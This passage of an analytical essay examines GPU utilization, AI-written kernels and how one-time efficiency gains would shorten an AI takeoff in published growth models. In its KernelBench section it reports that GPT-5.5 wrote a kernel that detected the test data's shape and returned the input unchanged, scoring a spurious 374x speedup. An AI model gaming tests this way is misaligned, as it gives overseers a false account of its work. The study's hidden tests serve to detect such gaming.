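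With 8,192 tokens, a full table has 67 million scores and takes up 134 megabytes at two bytes per score. A model makes many such tables in every layer. The inputs for one table are typically only about 6 megabytes. A standard implementation moves over 500 megabytes per table because it writes the scores to main memory, reads them back to calculate the weights, writes the weights, and reads those back for the average.

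Working in small blocks avoids this traffic, but each weight depends on all the scores. The model takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which isn't known until the last block. FlashAttention postpones the division:

1. It loads a block of inputs into fast memory on the chip and calculates their scores and exponentials.
2. It adds the exponentials to one running total. It also multiplies each exponential by its value and adds the results to a second running total.
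3. It discards the scores and loads the next block.
4. After the last block, it divides the second total by the first and writes only the answer to main memory.

Suppose three tokens have exponentials of 1, 3 and 4 and values of 10, 20 and 30. The standard method calculates weights of 1/8, 3/8 and 4/8, which give a weighted average of 23.75. If the first two tokens are in one block, FlashAttention's totals after that block are 4 for the exponentials and 70 for the values multiplied by their exponentials. The last token adds 4 to the first total and 120 to the second, and 190 divided by 8 is again 23.75.

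Exponentials can grow too large for the number format, so the kernel subtracts the highest score so far from each score before taking the exponential. When a higher score appears, the kernel multiplies both running totals by the same correction factor. The factor cancels in the final division, so the answer matches the standard one except for rounding.

FlashAttention can remove this traffic only once, because afterwards there are no large tables left in main memory. Engineers still have to rewrite the kernel for new chips. Nvidia lists an optimized version among the causes of the H100's 27% gain, and Stashuk and colleagues were still adapting it to the B200 in 2026. These rewrites mostly recover speed that the old code would have lost on the new hardware.

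### When a better algorithm lowers utilization

Mixture-of-experts models save FLOP but often lower utilization. In DeepSeek-V3, each token uses only about 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters, but the experts sit on many different GPUs. As Nvidia explains, every mixture-of-experts layer has to send each token to its experts and collect the results, in both the forward and backward passes. The design also leaves less computation to overlap with this communication.

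Patel and Nishball estimate that pre-training Llama 3 405B would cost $29.1 million, compared with about $5 million for DeepSeek-V3. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, but Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 uses. Yet Llama's estimated cost is only about six times as high. DeepSeek-V3's lower GPU utilization probably explains part of the difference, although the two estimates may also assume different prices for GPU time.

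Because u and S depend on each other, one can easily count the same gain twice. Suppose a layer of an ordinary model takes 10 milliseconds at 40% MFU. A mixture-of-experts version needs a fifth of the FLOP, but the GPUs have to exchange data for 4 milliseconds, so the layer takes 4 milliseconds and MFU falls to 20%. Better software could cut the exchange between GPUs to 2 milliseconds, the minimum the cables between them allow. The layer would then take 2 milliseconds and run five times as fast as the original.

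A forecaster who estimated the same total by multiplying two separate figures would get a result 3.5 times too high. The algorithm saves a factor of 5, and raising utilization from 20% to a ceiling of 70% would give another 3.5, for a total of 17.5. But the new algorithm caused utilization to fall from 40% to 20%, so recovering that loss isn't an additional gain over the original model. The 70% ceiling is also wrong, because the cables limit this algorithm to 40%.

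The mistake can be much bigger when the factors are larger. In *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*, Trask estimates how far AI's computing needs could fall. He multiplies a factor of at least 4,000 for using fewer parameters per token by at least 10 for smaller networks and 3.5 for ending most training. The product is at least 140,000, and over 5 billion with his upper estimates. He presents this as napkin math, but the factors overlap. If a model already skips the parameters it doesn't need for a token, deleting some of them saves much less computation.

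Utilization would also fall. If each token used only one in 4,000 parameters, an H100 would need about 1.2 million tokens in a batch, instead of about 300, to keep its arithmetic units busy. Batches that large are possible in training but very hard to reach when serving users.

### Three questions about a claimed gain

The GB300's 1.5-fold gain in six months would be 2.25-fold in a year if it continued. Whether to extrapolate such a gain depends partly on three questions.

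If this gain continued at the same pace, the GB300 would pass its 8-bit peak in about 16 months, so the gain can't continue for long on the same chip. The move from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can be repeated with smaller number formats, but only a few times.

A new technique may not add to earlier gains. With multi-token prediction, for example, a model predicts several tokens ahead and then checks the predictions together, using arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle while data arrives from memory. Large batches use the same idle capacity. Shan and colleagues found that multi-token prediction tends to make performance worse when batches are large, because checking the predictions then takes more time than it saves. Patel and colleagues found a related problem on AMD's chips, where several serving techniques worked well separately but gave disappointing results together.

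The best way to check whether a software gain carries over to the next chip is to compare both chips at the same age. Software improvements made the A100 2.5 times as fast as it was at launch, but a forecaster couldn't multiply that by the H100's 6.7-fold advantage, because that advantage was measured against the A100's original speed.

| Improvement | Repeats? | Adds to earlier gains? | Survives the next chip? |
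|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning kernels for one chip | With each new chip | Often just recovers lost speed | Mostly not |
| FlashAttention | No | Yes | Yes, with new code |
| Shorter numbers | At most twice more | Partly | Yes, if the chip supports them |
| Multi-token prediction | Not much | Only if arithmetic units are idle | Depends on the chip's balance |
| Better training algorithms | So far | Partly | Usually |

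A gain belongs in a long-run growth rate only if the answer to all three questions is yes. FlashAttention produced a lasting but one-time gain, while much of the gain from tuning for a particular chip is temporary. Better training algorithms come closest to meeting this standard, because researchers have kept finding new ones for more than a decade.

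## How fast a gain can be found and installed across a fleet

A one-time gain can still matter a great deal in a takeoff if it arrives quickly, but someone has to find it and operators have to install it. In training, the extra computation also has to add up before it produces a better model.

### The case for a sudden multiplier

Software costs almost nothing to copy. A developer with a kernel that makes a chip twice as fast can send the same file to a hundred chips or a hundred thousand, without building a factory or connecting a new data centre to the grid. Many programs also share kernels. PyTorch, a popular framework for writing AI programs, passes matrix multiplications to Nvidia's cuBLAS library, so a better version of that library can speed up thousands of programs whose developers have never written a kernel. Together AI advertises that programmers can switch from PyTorch's compiler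 to its own by changing one line of code.

New hardware spreads much more slowly than software. *GATE* assumes that 30% of chips go out of service each year. If operators replace them one for one with chips that are twice as fast, total capacity rises by 14% in the first six months and by 50% after about 2.3 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.3), when the new chips make up half the fleet. A kernel that doubled the speed of the old chips would double capacity as soon as operators had installed it everywhere.

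The difference is smaller in a growing fleet. If the depreciation rate is the same but the number of chips doubles every year, new chips outnumber old ones after about eight months. A company that buys chips this quickly doesn't have to wait years for better hardware to reach most of its fleet, so the ability to improve old chips is worth less to it.

This argument is right about copying, but it assumes that someone already has a program worth copying and that the program works on most of the fleet.

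### AlphaEvolve

AI systems have begun to look for such programs themselves. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that improves code. People supply a starting program and an automatic test that scores it. Language models propose changes, the test scores each new version, and a database stores the results so the models can build on the best ones. The method suits kernels well because a computer can measure their speed.

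AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up, or tile, a large matrix multiplication in Gemini, Google's main AI model. The kernel became 23% faster, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of the training time. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve was competing with tilings designed by human experts, so the baseline was strong. AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster, but Google DeepMind doesn't report the effect on a whole model.

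AlphaEvolve also wrote a simple rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. That is a lot of machines, but it equals less than four days of progress if effective compute doubles every year. AlphaEvolve simplified a circuit for Google's own AI chips too, but that improvement had to wait for the next generation of chips.

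The time saved in finding these gains may matter more for takeoff than their size. Google DeepMind says kernel optimization that used to take experts weeks now takes days of automated experiments.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the agent a core part of the company's infrastructure. In two days, the agent had found better rules for what to keep in a cache, work that had previously taken people months. The update gives no new figures for recovered computing resources or Gemini's training time, and the big speedups it reports are from customers. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, made its models of molecular forces about four times as fast. These companies probably started with less carefully tuned code than Google's.

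Google made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026. InfoQ (2026) quotes a programmer who had seen some people say the approach would never work for them and others watch it do months of their work in an hour. The programmer thought both groups were right. Another doubted that it would help with ordinary business software, where success is hard to define. This is less of a problem for utilization, which has a clear score.

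### KernelBench and stricter tests

KernelBench (2025) is the best-known public test of AI-written kernels. It contains 250 PyTorch programs, and a model must write a faster kernel for each. Of the programs, 100 perform a single operation, 100 perform a short chain of operations, and 50 are whole networks.

Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, reports that the best models at first matched PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the problems. CUDA Agent, a later system that practises writing kernels with feedback on their correctness and speed, reportedly beat PyTorch's own compiler on all the single operations and chains and on 92% of the networks. These percentages don't measure the size of the gain, because a kernel 1% faster counts as much as one twice as fast.

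Scores on KernelBench also depend heavily on the test conditions. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) identified two problems with the original version. The first is a slow baseline. By default, PyTorch multiplies 32-bit numbers at full precision, but Nvidia's chips since the A100 can shorten the numbers to the TF32 format and multiply them on much faster matrix units, with little loss of accuracy. An AI-written kernel could therefore appear much faster than PyTorch just by using TF32, which programmers can turn on with one line of code.

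Second, models can exploit the test data. One task asked for a kernel for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. All the test inputs lay between 0 and 1, so the correct output was the same as the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the shape of the test data and returned the data unchanged. The kernel passed and scored a speedup of 374 times.

Zhang and colleagues turned on TF32 in the baseline and added hidden tests with inputs that were three times as large, a hundredth as large or opposite in sign. In May 2026 they gave seven leading models five attempts at each problem and ran the kernels on Nvidia's H200. GPT-5.5 did best, but its average speed relative to PyTorch fell from 1.43× under the original rules to 0.88× under the new ones. No model beat PyTorch on average at any level of difficulty.

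The baseline caused most of the drop. On the chains of operations, TF32 alone reduced GPT-5.5's score from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden tests then lowered it to 0.85×. Exploiting the test data mattered more for single operations, where the hidden tests alone reduced the score from 1.37× to 1.17×.

A set of kernels that scores 0.88× can still be useful, because the score counts every kernel that gives correct answers, even if it is slower than the old one. Suppose a model writes one kernel that runs at 1.5 times PyTorch's speed and another that runs at half its speed. Their geometric mean is 0.87×, but a sensible developer would install only the first. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on about half of all problems and on 65% of the chains.

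Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% used more memory at their peak than PyTorch did. A company serving a language model needs that memory for its users' caches, so a faster kernel that uses more memory could reduce the number of people the company can serve at once.

Unlike CUDA Agent, the models in this study also couldn't run their code and correct it, so Diario TI rightly says that the results don't refute CUDA Agent's. But they are a reason to check how many of CUDA Agent's kernels would pass the same hidden tests.

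Other systems that receive feedback have done well too. PyTorch's *KernelAgent*, which uses measurements from the chip to guide its revisions, reportedly achieved an average speedup of 1.56 times over a default PyTorch baseline on KernelBench's single operations. According to *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a University of Washington team won three prizes at the contest, which had 245 submissions, with kernels written entirely by AI agents, though people still set the direction of the work.

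Kernels that coordinate several GPUs are much harder to write. Together AI's *ParallelKernelBench* collects 87 such problems from real software. GPT-5.5 solved 28 of them on the first attempt, and 22 of its solutions were faster than the original code. When Gemini 3 Pro could test and revise its work, it went from 24 correct solutions to 35, but stopped improving after about 20 revisions. One AI-written kernel cut a step from 321 microseconds to 88, although the hardware could in theory do it in 5. Large models run on many GPUs, so this weakness probably limits how much AI can currently speed up the most expensive jobs in a fleet.

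### Results from companies that run or sell AI systems

Companies report bigger gains from their own systems, but nobody independent has checked most of these figures. Li, Khudia and Jin's *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* describes Proteus, a kernel-writing system at the data company Databricks. In tests on Nvidia's B200 with parts of Qwen 3.5 122B, an open language model, its kernels ran 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best ones in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models.

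The one kernel that Li and colleagues discuss in detail did less well. The best of more than 30 candidates was 1.6 times as fast as the baseline, and only for one input size. Li and colleagues don't report how much faster the whole model became, and they don't claim that Databricks has installed the kernels across its fleet.

Together AI's *Benchmarking inference at scale* (2026) claims that its whole serving system produces 31% more tokens per second than the next fastest open-source system on the same hardware, under a realistic load from coding agents. It attributes the gain to rewritten kernels and other changes, and doesn't say that AI wrote any of them. Human experts can still find large gains. For a voice company, Together AI's engineers wrote a single kernel that runs an entire model, which cut the time to produce the first 64 tokens from 281 milliseconds to 77.

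The clearest whole-model gain from an AI agent comes from AMD. *GEAK Agent-Driven Optimization of the DeepSeekV4 MLA Kernel* reports that a better attention kernel made DeepSeek V4 produce 2.1 times as many tokens per second on AMD's MI355 chip, with 32 requests running at once. The old kernel must therefore have taken up more than half of the running time. That is typical of a new model whose software for the chip is still immature, so a mature system would probably gain much less.

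*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a similar agent, which Meta uses for the models that recommend posts and advertisements. Meta reports that the agent cut the time to develop a kernel from weeks to hours.

### Why a 52-fold speedup doesn't mean 52-fold headroom

Anthropic reported a much larger speedup in June 2026. It said that on a task of optimizing training code, its models had gone from making the code they were given run 3 times as fast to making it run 52 times as fast.

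If the code became 52 times faster while doing the same amount of arithmetic, it must have started at less than 2% of the machine's peak. A training run that starts at 40% of peak can't improve as much, because it would have to reach 2,080% of peak.

Suppose the starting code ran at 1% of peak and the best model raised it to 52%. If the same model brought a well-tuned fleet from 40% to 52%, the fleet would speed up by a factor of only 1.3. The rise in speedup from 3x to 52x is good evidence that AI systems have become better at finding speedups, which could help a fleet reach its ceiling sooner, but it is not evidence that the ceiling is higher.

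### Checking a new kernel

Before installing a kernel, engineers need to know that its answers are right. This is harder to check because two correct kernels can give slightly different answers. Computers round their results, so the order of operations matters. For example, on a computer that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

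A test therefore has to accept small differences. Zhang and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.001. But a training run repeats the same operations over a huge number of steps, and tiny errors in the same direction could add up. Engineers might reasonably want to train a smaller model once with each kernel and compare the results before they risk an expensive run.

Speed measurements can also be wrong. Some of Proteus's early kernels looked fast because they reused compiled code from a previous attempt. Others launched a whole batch of GPU work as one unit, while the baseline launched each piece separately. Li and colleagues responded by timing the new kernel and the baseline the same way, hiding some of the tests, and flagging implausible speedups, such as any above 100x. They found that checking kernels had become the bottleneck, because an AI system can write many drafts in parallel but each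 draft needs repeated tests on a real GPU.

A large company has enough GPUs to run these tests quickly. Suppose it needs 4,000 kernels for different operations, models, chips and input sizes, and an agent tests 50 drafts of each for five minutes per draft. This would take about 17,000 GPU-hours, or 17 hours on 1,000 GPUs. Testing whole models would add to this, but the computation alone wouldn't delay a fleet-wide gain by much.

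### Installing it across a fleet

A fleet needs so many kernels because fast code tends to be specialised. Proteus's best kernel in the detailed example worked for batches of four, so a server with a different batch size would need another one. *KernelEvolve* describes the same problem at Meta, where engineers must support many kinds of model, operation and chip. Writing a kernel for every combination used to take too much expert time. AI agents could remove most of the delay this causes, but engineers would then have thousands of extra kernels to maintain.

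Installation is fastest when it doesn't require every user to cooperate. The 608 Nvidia training jobs that Pedersen and colleagues studied came from 26 users and had 80 configurations. On the company's wider fleet, most workloads didn't report MFU because engineers would have had to adapt each training program. Pedersen and colleagues avoided this by reading counters on the chips, which required no changes to the programs. A better kernel could likewise reach users through a shared library, but a gain that required changes to each program would spread much more slowly.

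Shared code spreads mistakes as easily as gains. The debugging option that slowed training in Nvidia's robotics lab had entered the lab's main code repository, so anyone who used the latest version would get it. That option only wasted time, but a kernel that occasionally gave wrong answers could do much more damage before anyone noticed.

Operators usually release important software in stages. They might install a new kernel on 1% of servers, compare its errors and speed with those of the old one, and then expand to 10%, 50% and all of them. If each stage lasts a week, the last servers receive the kernel three weeks after the first.

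People may also want to read the code. Google DeepMind lists readability among the advantages of AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, because engineers could understand it, debug it and predict its behavior. Low-level GPU code is much harder to read. If a person took a day to approve each kernel, one engineer would need over ten years to approve 4,000. A company in a hurry could rely on automated tests instead, but this would raise the risk of a fault that affects the whole fleet.

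Training runs already in progress don't necessarily delay the installation of faster software for long. Pedersen and colleagues followed about 30 days of training on 6,144 GPUs, split into 174 jobs. The average job lasted about four hours, and each new one was a chance to load different software. Engineers changed the number format several times during the run to help with debugging. But they might still prefer to leave a working kernel alone, because if training went wrong after a change, they would have to find out whether the new kernel was responsible.

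Finally, a laboratory can install software only on the chips it controls. If a company with 20% of the world's AI chips doubles its utilization and keeps the method secret, the world's effective compute rises by 20%, and the company's share rises from 20% to 33%. The gain reaches everyone only if the company publishes the method or others find it independently. FlashAttention spread widely because its developers published it, but laboratories racing each other through a takeoff would have a strong reason to keep such methods secret. Nvidia has the opposite incentive, since faster software makes its chips more attractive, so a gain in its libraries could reach many companies at once.

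### Accumulating the gain in training

Inference capacity rises as soon as a faster kernel is in use. A server that produces twice as many tokens per second can do twice as much work from then on.

Training is different because a model reflects all the computation that went into it. Suppose useful training compute grows at a continuous rate g, and at time 0 utilization rises by a factor F. Without the gain, the total accumulated by time t would be e^(gt) times the total at time 0. The gain leaves the old computation unchanged and multiplies everything after it by F. The accumulated total is therefore larger than it would have been by this factor:

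increase in accumulated compute = F − (F − 1) × e^(−gt)

The result is 1 at time 0, which means no change yet. As t increases, the last term shrinks and the result approaches F. Half of the extra gain has arrived after ln 2 ÷ g years, when e^(−gt) is one half. If compute grows fivefold a year, as the International AI Safety Report estimates for the largest training runs, g is 1.61 and half of the extra gain arrives in about five months.

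The table shows how a doubling of utilization affects the accumulated total at two growth rates.

| Time since the gain | Compute doubles each year | Compute grows fivefold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06× | 1.13× |
| 3 months | 1.16× | 1.33× |
| 5 months | 1.25× | 1.49× |
| 12 months | 1.50× | 1.80× |
| 24 months | 1.75× | 1.96× |

A sudden rise in utilization shows up sooner in total training compute when compute is growing quickly, because old training soon becomes a small part of the total. It would take longer to show up if chip purchases slowed.

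This formula fits a developer who keeps building on earlier models. If the developer trains a new model from scratch, only the computation in that run counts. A run that starts just after utilization doubles gets the full factor of 2, but nobody can use the model until the run ends. If the run would have taken 100 days, the developer can finish the planned model in 50 days or train a better one for the full 100.

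A gain that arrives during a run has a smaller effect. If utilization doubles on day 50 of a 100-day run, the second half takes 25 days and the model is ready on day 75. The developer could instead continue to day 100 and use 1.5 times the planned compute. The extra compute would have to go into training on more data, because developers normally choose a model's size before they start.

### How sudden a gain could be

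The time needed to find the gain is the hardest part to estimate, because AI has gradually become better at writing kernels. In 2025, the best models matched PyTorch on fewer than 20% of KernelBench problems. By May 2026, they beat it on about half under stricter rules, though the comparison isn't exact because the later result counts the best of five attempts. If this gradual improvement continues, companies will probably install part of the gain after each new model release, and there may not be much left to install by the time AI can find all of it.

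Small improvements also take time to add up. Doubling Gemini's training speed would take about 70 gains the size of AlphaEvolve's 1% saving, or 16 months at one gain a week. But hundreds of AI agents could work on different kernels at the same time. A sudden jump is most likely after the release of a model that is much better at optimization than its predecessors, or on a new chip that nobody has had time to tune.

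A company that already has the kernels and a large serving fleet could plausibly double its inference capacity within one to three months. Most of that time would go into checking the kernels and releasing them in stages. The increase would be sudden even in a takeoff lasting only a year or two.

Training would take longer to benefit. If installation took two months and the next large training run took another three or four, the first model to benefit fully would appear after five or six months. That is still much faster than replacing half of a fleet. But a tenth of Davidson's simulated takeoffs last less than 0.8 years (about ten months), and in those the first such model would arrive more than halfway through.

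## What a one-time gain does inside a research feedback loop

Once AI systems do research, a developer that uses its chips better can run more of these systems. They may then find better software, which lets the developer run even more. The importance of a one-time gain in utilization depends on the strength of this loop. Without the loop, the gain only provides part of the progress that AI still has to make.

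### A gain without feedback

In Davidson's toy model, which has no feedback, effective compute grows by an average of 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year and takes 8 years to cover the 4 OOMs of his takeoff. A gain in utilization covers part of those 4 OOMs at once.

| Gain in utilization | Distance covered | Time saved | Takeoff lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.3 OOM | 0.6 years | 7.4 years |
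| 2.5× | 0.4 OOM | 0.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 5× | 0.7 OOM | 1.4 years | 6.6 years |

These figures use the average pace, but the toy model's pace falls from 0.7 to 0.4 OOM a year during the takeoff. The gain removes the last and slowest stretch, so a 2.5x gain would save about a year.

The gain shortens the takeoff only if it arrives while the takeoff is under way. Suppose AI would otherwise reach the start of the takeoff in year 5 and the end in year 13, progressing at a steady 0.5 OOM a year, and utilization then rises once by a factor of 2.5.

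| Gain arrives | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends | Takeoff lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Year 5 | Year 13 | 8 years |
| Year 2 | Year 4.2 | Year 12.2 | 8 years |
| Year 4.6 | Year 4.6 | Year 12.2 | 7.6 years |
| Year 8 | Year 5 | Year 12.2 | 7.2 years |

A gain in year 2 moves the dates of partial and full automation by the same amount. In year 4.6, AI is 0.2 OOM below the threshold for partial automation, and a gain then puts it 0.2 OOM above. Full automation arrives in year 12.2 in all three cases, so the timing of the kernel improvements doesn't affect that date, but it does affect how long society has between partial and full automation.

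AI systems already write kernels. If they and human engineers use up most of the headroom for optimization before AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, the takeoff will start sooner but won't be shorter.

### A toy equation for the loop

To add feedback, replace the research budget in *GATE*'s equation with AI researchers that run on chips, and leave out the ceiling:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × (u × K × S)^λ

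K is the combined peak speed of the chips, and S covers only algorithms, so u × K × S is effective compute. This toy equation is much simpler than the published models. As before, λ measures how strongly growth responds to research input, φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is λ/φ. The examples below use a λ of 0.4, the estimate for human labour that *GATE* started from.

Collecting the two powers of S gives:

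growth rate of S = θ × (u × K)^λ × S^(λ − φ)

Each improvement in software slows the next one if r is below 1, where λ − φ is negative, and speeds it up if r is above 1. Utilization appears only in the product u × K, so doubling it has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

### When software research needs more chips to keep going

Suppose r is below 1 and the stock of chips grows exponentially at a rate k. More chips raise the growth rate of S, while new ideas becoming harder to find lowers it. The two effects balance when λ × k equals (φ − λ) times the growth rate of S. Software then grows at k × r/(1 − r), which equals the growth rate of chips when r is 0.5.

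On this path, S is proportional to (u × K)^(r/(1 − r)). Effective compute is S × u × K, so it is proportional to (u × K)^(1/(1 − r)). A one-time gain in utilization therefore eventually raises effective compute in proportion to u^(1/(1 − r)). When r is 0.5, doubling utilization eventually quadruples effective compute. Better use of the chips contributes one factor of 2, and the software improvements that the extra AI researchers find contribute the other.

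This is still a level effect, because growth eventually returns to its old rate. The second factor also takes a long time to arrive. The next table assumes that chips double every year, with λ = 0.4 and φ = 0.8.

| Time since utilization doubled | Increase in software | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 2× |
| 1 year | 1.2× | 2.4× |
| 3 years | 1.5× | 3.0× |
| 5 years | 1.7× | 3.4× |
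| 10 years | 1.9× | 3.9× |
| Eventually | 2× | 4× |

A takeoff of three years would be over when only about half of the extra software had arrived.

Doubling utilization u is equivalent to doubling the chip stock K, so it can at most put the world where it would have been after the next doubling of the chip stock. If chips double every year, it brings every later date forward by at most one year, whatever the value of r. When r is close to 1, doubling utilization eventually multiplies effective compute by much more, a factor of 16 at an r of 0.75 and about 1,000 at 0.9. But effective compute also grows much faster in those cases, so the larger factor saves no more time. Without feedback, but with the same growth in software, doubling utilization would save only half a year at an r of 0.5.

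### When software research can keep going without more chips

When r is exactly 1, the two powers of S cancel, so with a constant stock of chips, software grows at a constant rate of θ × (u × K)^λ. Doubling utilization multiplies this rate by 2^0.4, or 1.32, for as long as utilization stays high, so this one-time gain has a growth effect. Software that had been doubling every year would improve by a factor of about 97 in five years instead of 32.

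When r is above 1, growth keeps accelerating. With a constant stock of chips, the gain multiplies the speed of research by u^λ at every level of software, so the time to reach any given level falls by the same factor. Doubling utilization cuts that time by 24%. The next table uses an r of 1.25 and assumes that software would initially double every year.

| Improvement in software | Without the gain | With utilization doubled at the start | Time saved |
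|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 3.0 years | 2.3 years | 0.7 years |
| 100× | 5.6 years | 4.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 1,000× | 7.7 years | 5.8 years | 1.9 years |
| 10,000× | 9.4 years | 7.1 years | 2.3 years |

Here the time saved keeps growing, and an early gain saves more time than a late one. If utilization doubles only after software has already improved 100-fold, the last two orders of magnitude take 2.9 years instead of 3.8, for a total saving of 0.9 years.

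The table covers only software, but a takeoff depends on effective compute, which also includes the direct factor of 2. With both included, the time to gain 4 OOMs of effective compute falls from 9.4 years to 6.8, or by 28%. Only about half a year of that saving would have occurred without faster research.

Larger gains in utilization have larger effects, though less than proportionally when chips are constant:

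| Gain in utilization | Eventual gain in effective compute, r = 0.5, growing chips | Software growth, r = 1, constant chips | Time to any software level, r above 1, constant chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4× | 32% faster | 24% less |
| 2.5× | 6.3× | 44% faster | 31% less |
| 5× | 25× | 90% faster | 47% less |

Utilization doesn't change r, which depends only on the exponents λ and φ. A better kernel can speed up a loop that is already accelerating, but it can't make a slowing loop accelerate. Suppose successive doublings of software would take 3, 3.6 and 4.3 months. Doubling utilization shortens them to 2.3, 2.7 and 3.3 months, but each still takes 20% longer than the one before.

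Davidson's full model gives a median takeoff of 2.9 years. Two rough calculations suggest how much doubling utilization at the start might shorten it. Without any amplification, the doubling covers 0.3 of the 4 OOMs, or 7.5% of the distance, which saves between two and three months. The 28% reduction from the toy equation would save about ten months. The full model also includes people, growing chip stocks and various bottlenecks, so the effect probably lies between these two estimates.

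### Limits, people and money

The toy equation leaves out the limits to software. If S has a maximum, it reaches that maximum with or without better kernels, so the amplification disappears and effective compute ends up higher by only the original factor u.

It also leaves out human researchers. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, guesses in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that AI could do between a quarter and half of AI research tasks in January 2026. In its model, people concentrate on the remaining tasks and AI is never the bottleneck, so automating half the tasks doubles the speed of research labour, but running twice as many copies of the same AI adds nothing. The loop is therefore likely to be much weaker early in a takeoff than the value of r implies.

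*GATE* models the research input as money, so better utilization could speed up software research only by leading the planner to spend more on it. Even doubling the budget would raise software's growth rate by just 10%.

But money can also strengthen the loop. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, include a loop in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. They say this works for a single company as well as for the whole economy. A developer that doubled utilization could sell more AI from the same chips and spend some of the revenue on new ones. K would then grow faster than in the toy equation.

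### Ideas and experiments

AI research needs ideas and experiments to test them. A better algorithm lets a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, but it may not provide more compute for experiments. A better kernel can do both, so a gain in usable compute matters more if experiments are the bottleneck.

The equations in a later paper by Davidson and a coauthor make it possible to put numbers on the difference. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, combine cognitive labour, L, with compute for experiments, C:

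research input = L^α × C^(1 − α)

Software progress depends on this input raised to the power λ, and their median values are 0.5 for α and 0.6 for λ. They assume L rises in proportion to software, while C stays constant. Doubling S therefore multiplies the speed of research by 2^0.3, an increase of 23%, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. Their model has no term for utilization, but doubling utilization would double both L and C and multiply the speed by 2^0.6, an increase of 52%. The time needed to reach any software level would fall by 34%, compared with 19% if the gain increased only the number of AI researchers.

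One of the main disputes about takeoff is how much experiments limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If a company already uses that much of its compute for experiments, a large number of AI researchers might soon be waiting for chips. Davidson and Houlden report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software-only explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress.

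Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If that continues, each experiment will need less compute as software improves, and progress could keep accelerating on the same chips. AI researchers might also choose experiments more carefully, make fewer mistakes and learn more from small tests.

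The evidence doesn't settle the matter. Cunningham and colleagues describe an attempt by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu to estimate how well labour can replace experiment compute, using changes in their relative prices, as inconclusive. Davidson and Houlden mention interviews in which AI researchers said that they would make 40% slower progress with a tenth of the compute. If the same relation held for increases, doubling compute would speed up research by about 17%. The published models differ a great deal on this point:

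| Basis | Speedup from doubling compute for experiments alone |
|---|---|
| Researchers' answers about a tenfold cut | 17% |
| Davidson and Houlden's median values | 23% |
| Middle of METR's assumed ranges | 61% |

The METR figure comes from multiplying research speed by physical compute raised to a power of about 0.7. In that model, doubling utilization would also make AI more capable and let it automate more tasks, but at the middle of the ranges this would add only about 2% to research speed. Nearly all of the benefit would come from experiments.

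In the appendix to their paper, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of how compute can hold back good algorithms:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose A is 8 and T is 4, so capability is 16. Better algorithms don't help, because there isn't enough compute to exploit the existing ones. Doubling T raises capability to 64. If AI development were anything like this, doubling utilization would raise capability far more than doubling algorithmic efficiency. They offer the equation as a limiting case, and say that existing algorithms may suit large training runs only because researchers had no reason to look for others.

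There may also be more room for improvement in experiments than in final training runs. The 608 research jobs in Nvidia's study averaged 25% utilization, so if the ceiling is 70%, utilization could rise by a factor of 2.8. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, that increase in experiments alone would speed up research by 36%. But many experiments involve new designs that need their own kernels, and tuning a kernel for a test that runs once may not be worthwhile unless AI can do it quickly and cheaply.

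On the pessimistic view, research is limited by experiments, and better kernels let researchers run more of them. On Eth and Davidson's view, better algorithms also allow more experiments, so doubling utilization has no special advantage over doubling algorithmic efficiency. Higher utilization still speeds up research, but it has far less room left to improve than algorithmic efficiency does.

### Compared with a software intelligence explosion

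Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after AI fully automates AI research, with no growth in compute. They imagine AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their main inputs are all wide ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
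| Room for software to improve | 6 OOMs | 11 OOMs | 16 OOMs |

Their r differs slightly from the r in the toy equation. Because compute for experiments stays constant, it counts only the contribution of cognitive labour and equals λ × α/β, where β plays the role of φ. The median values of λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 give r = 1.2.

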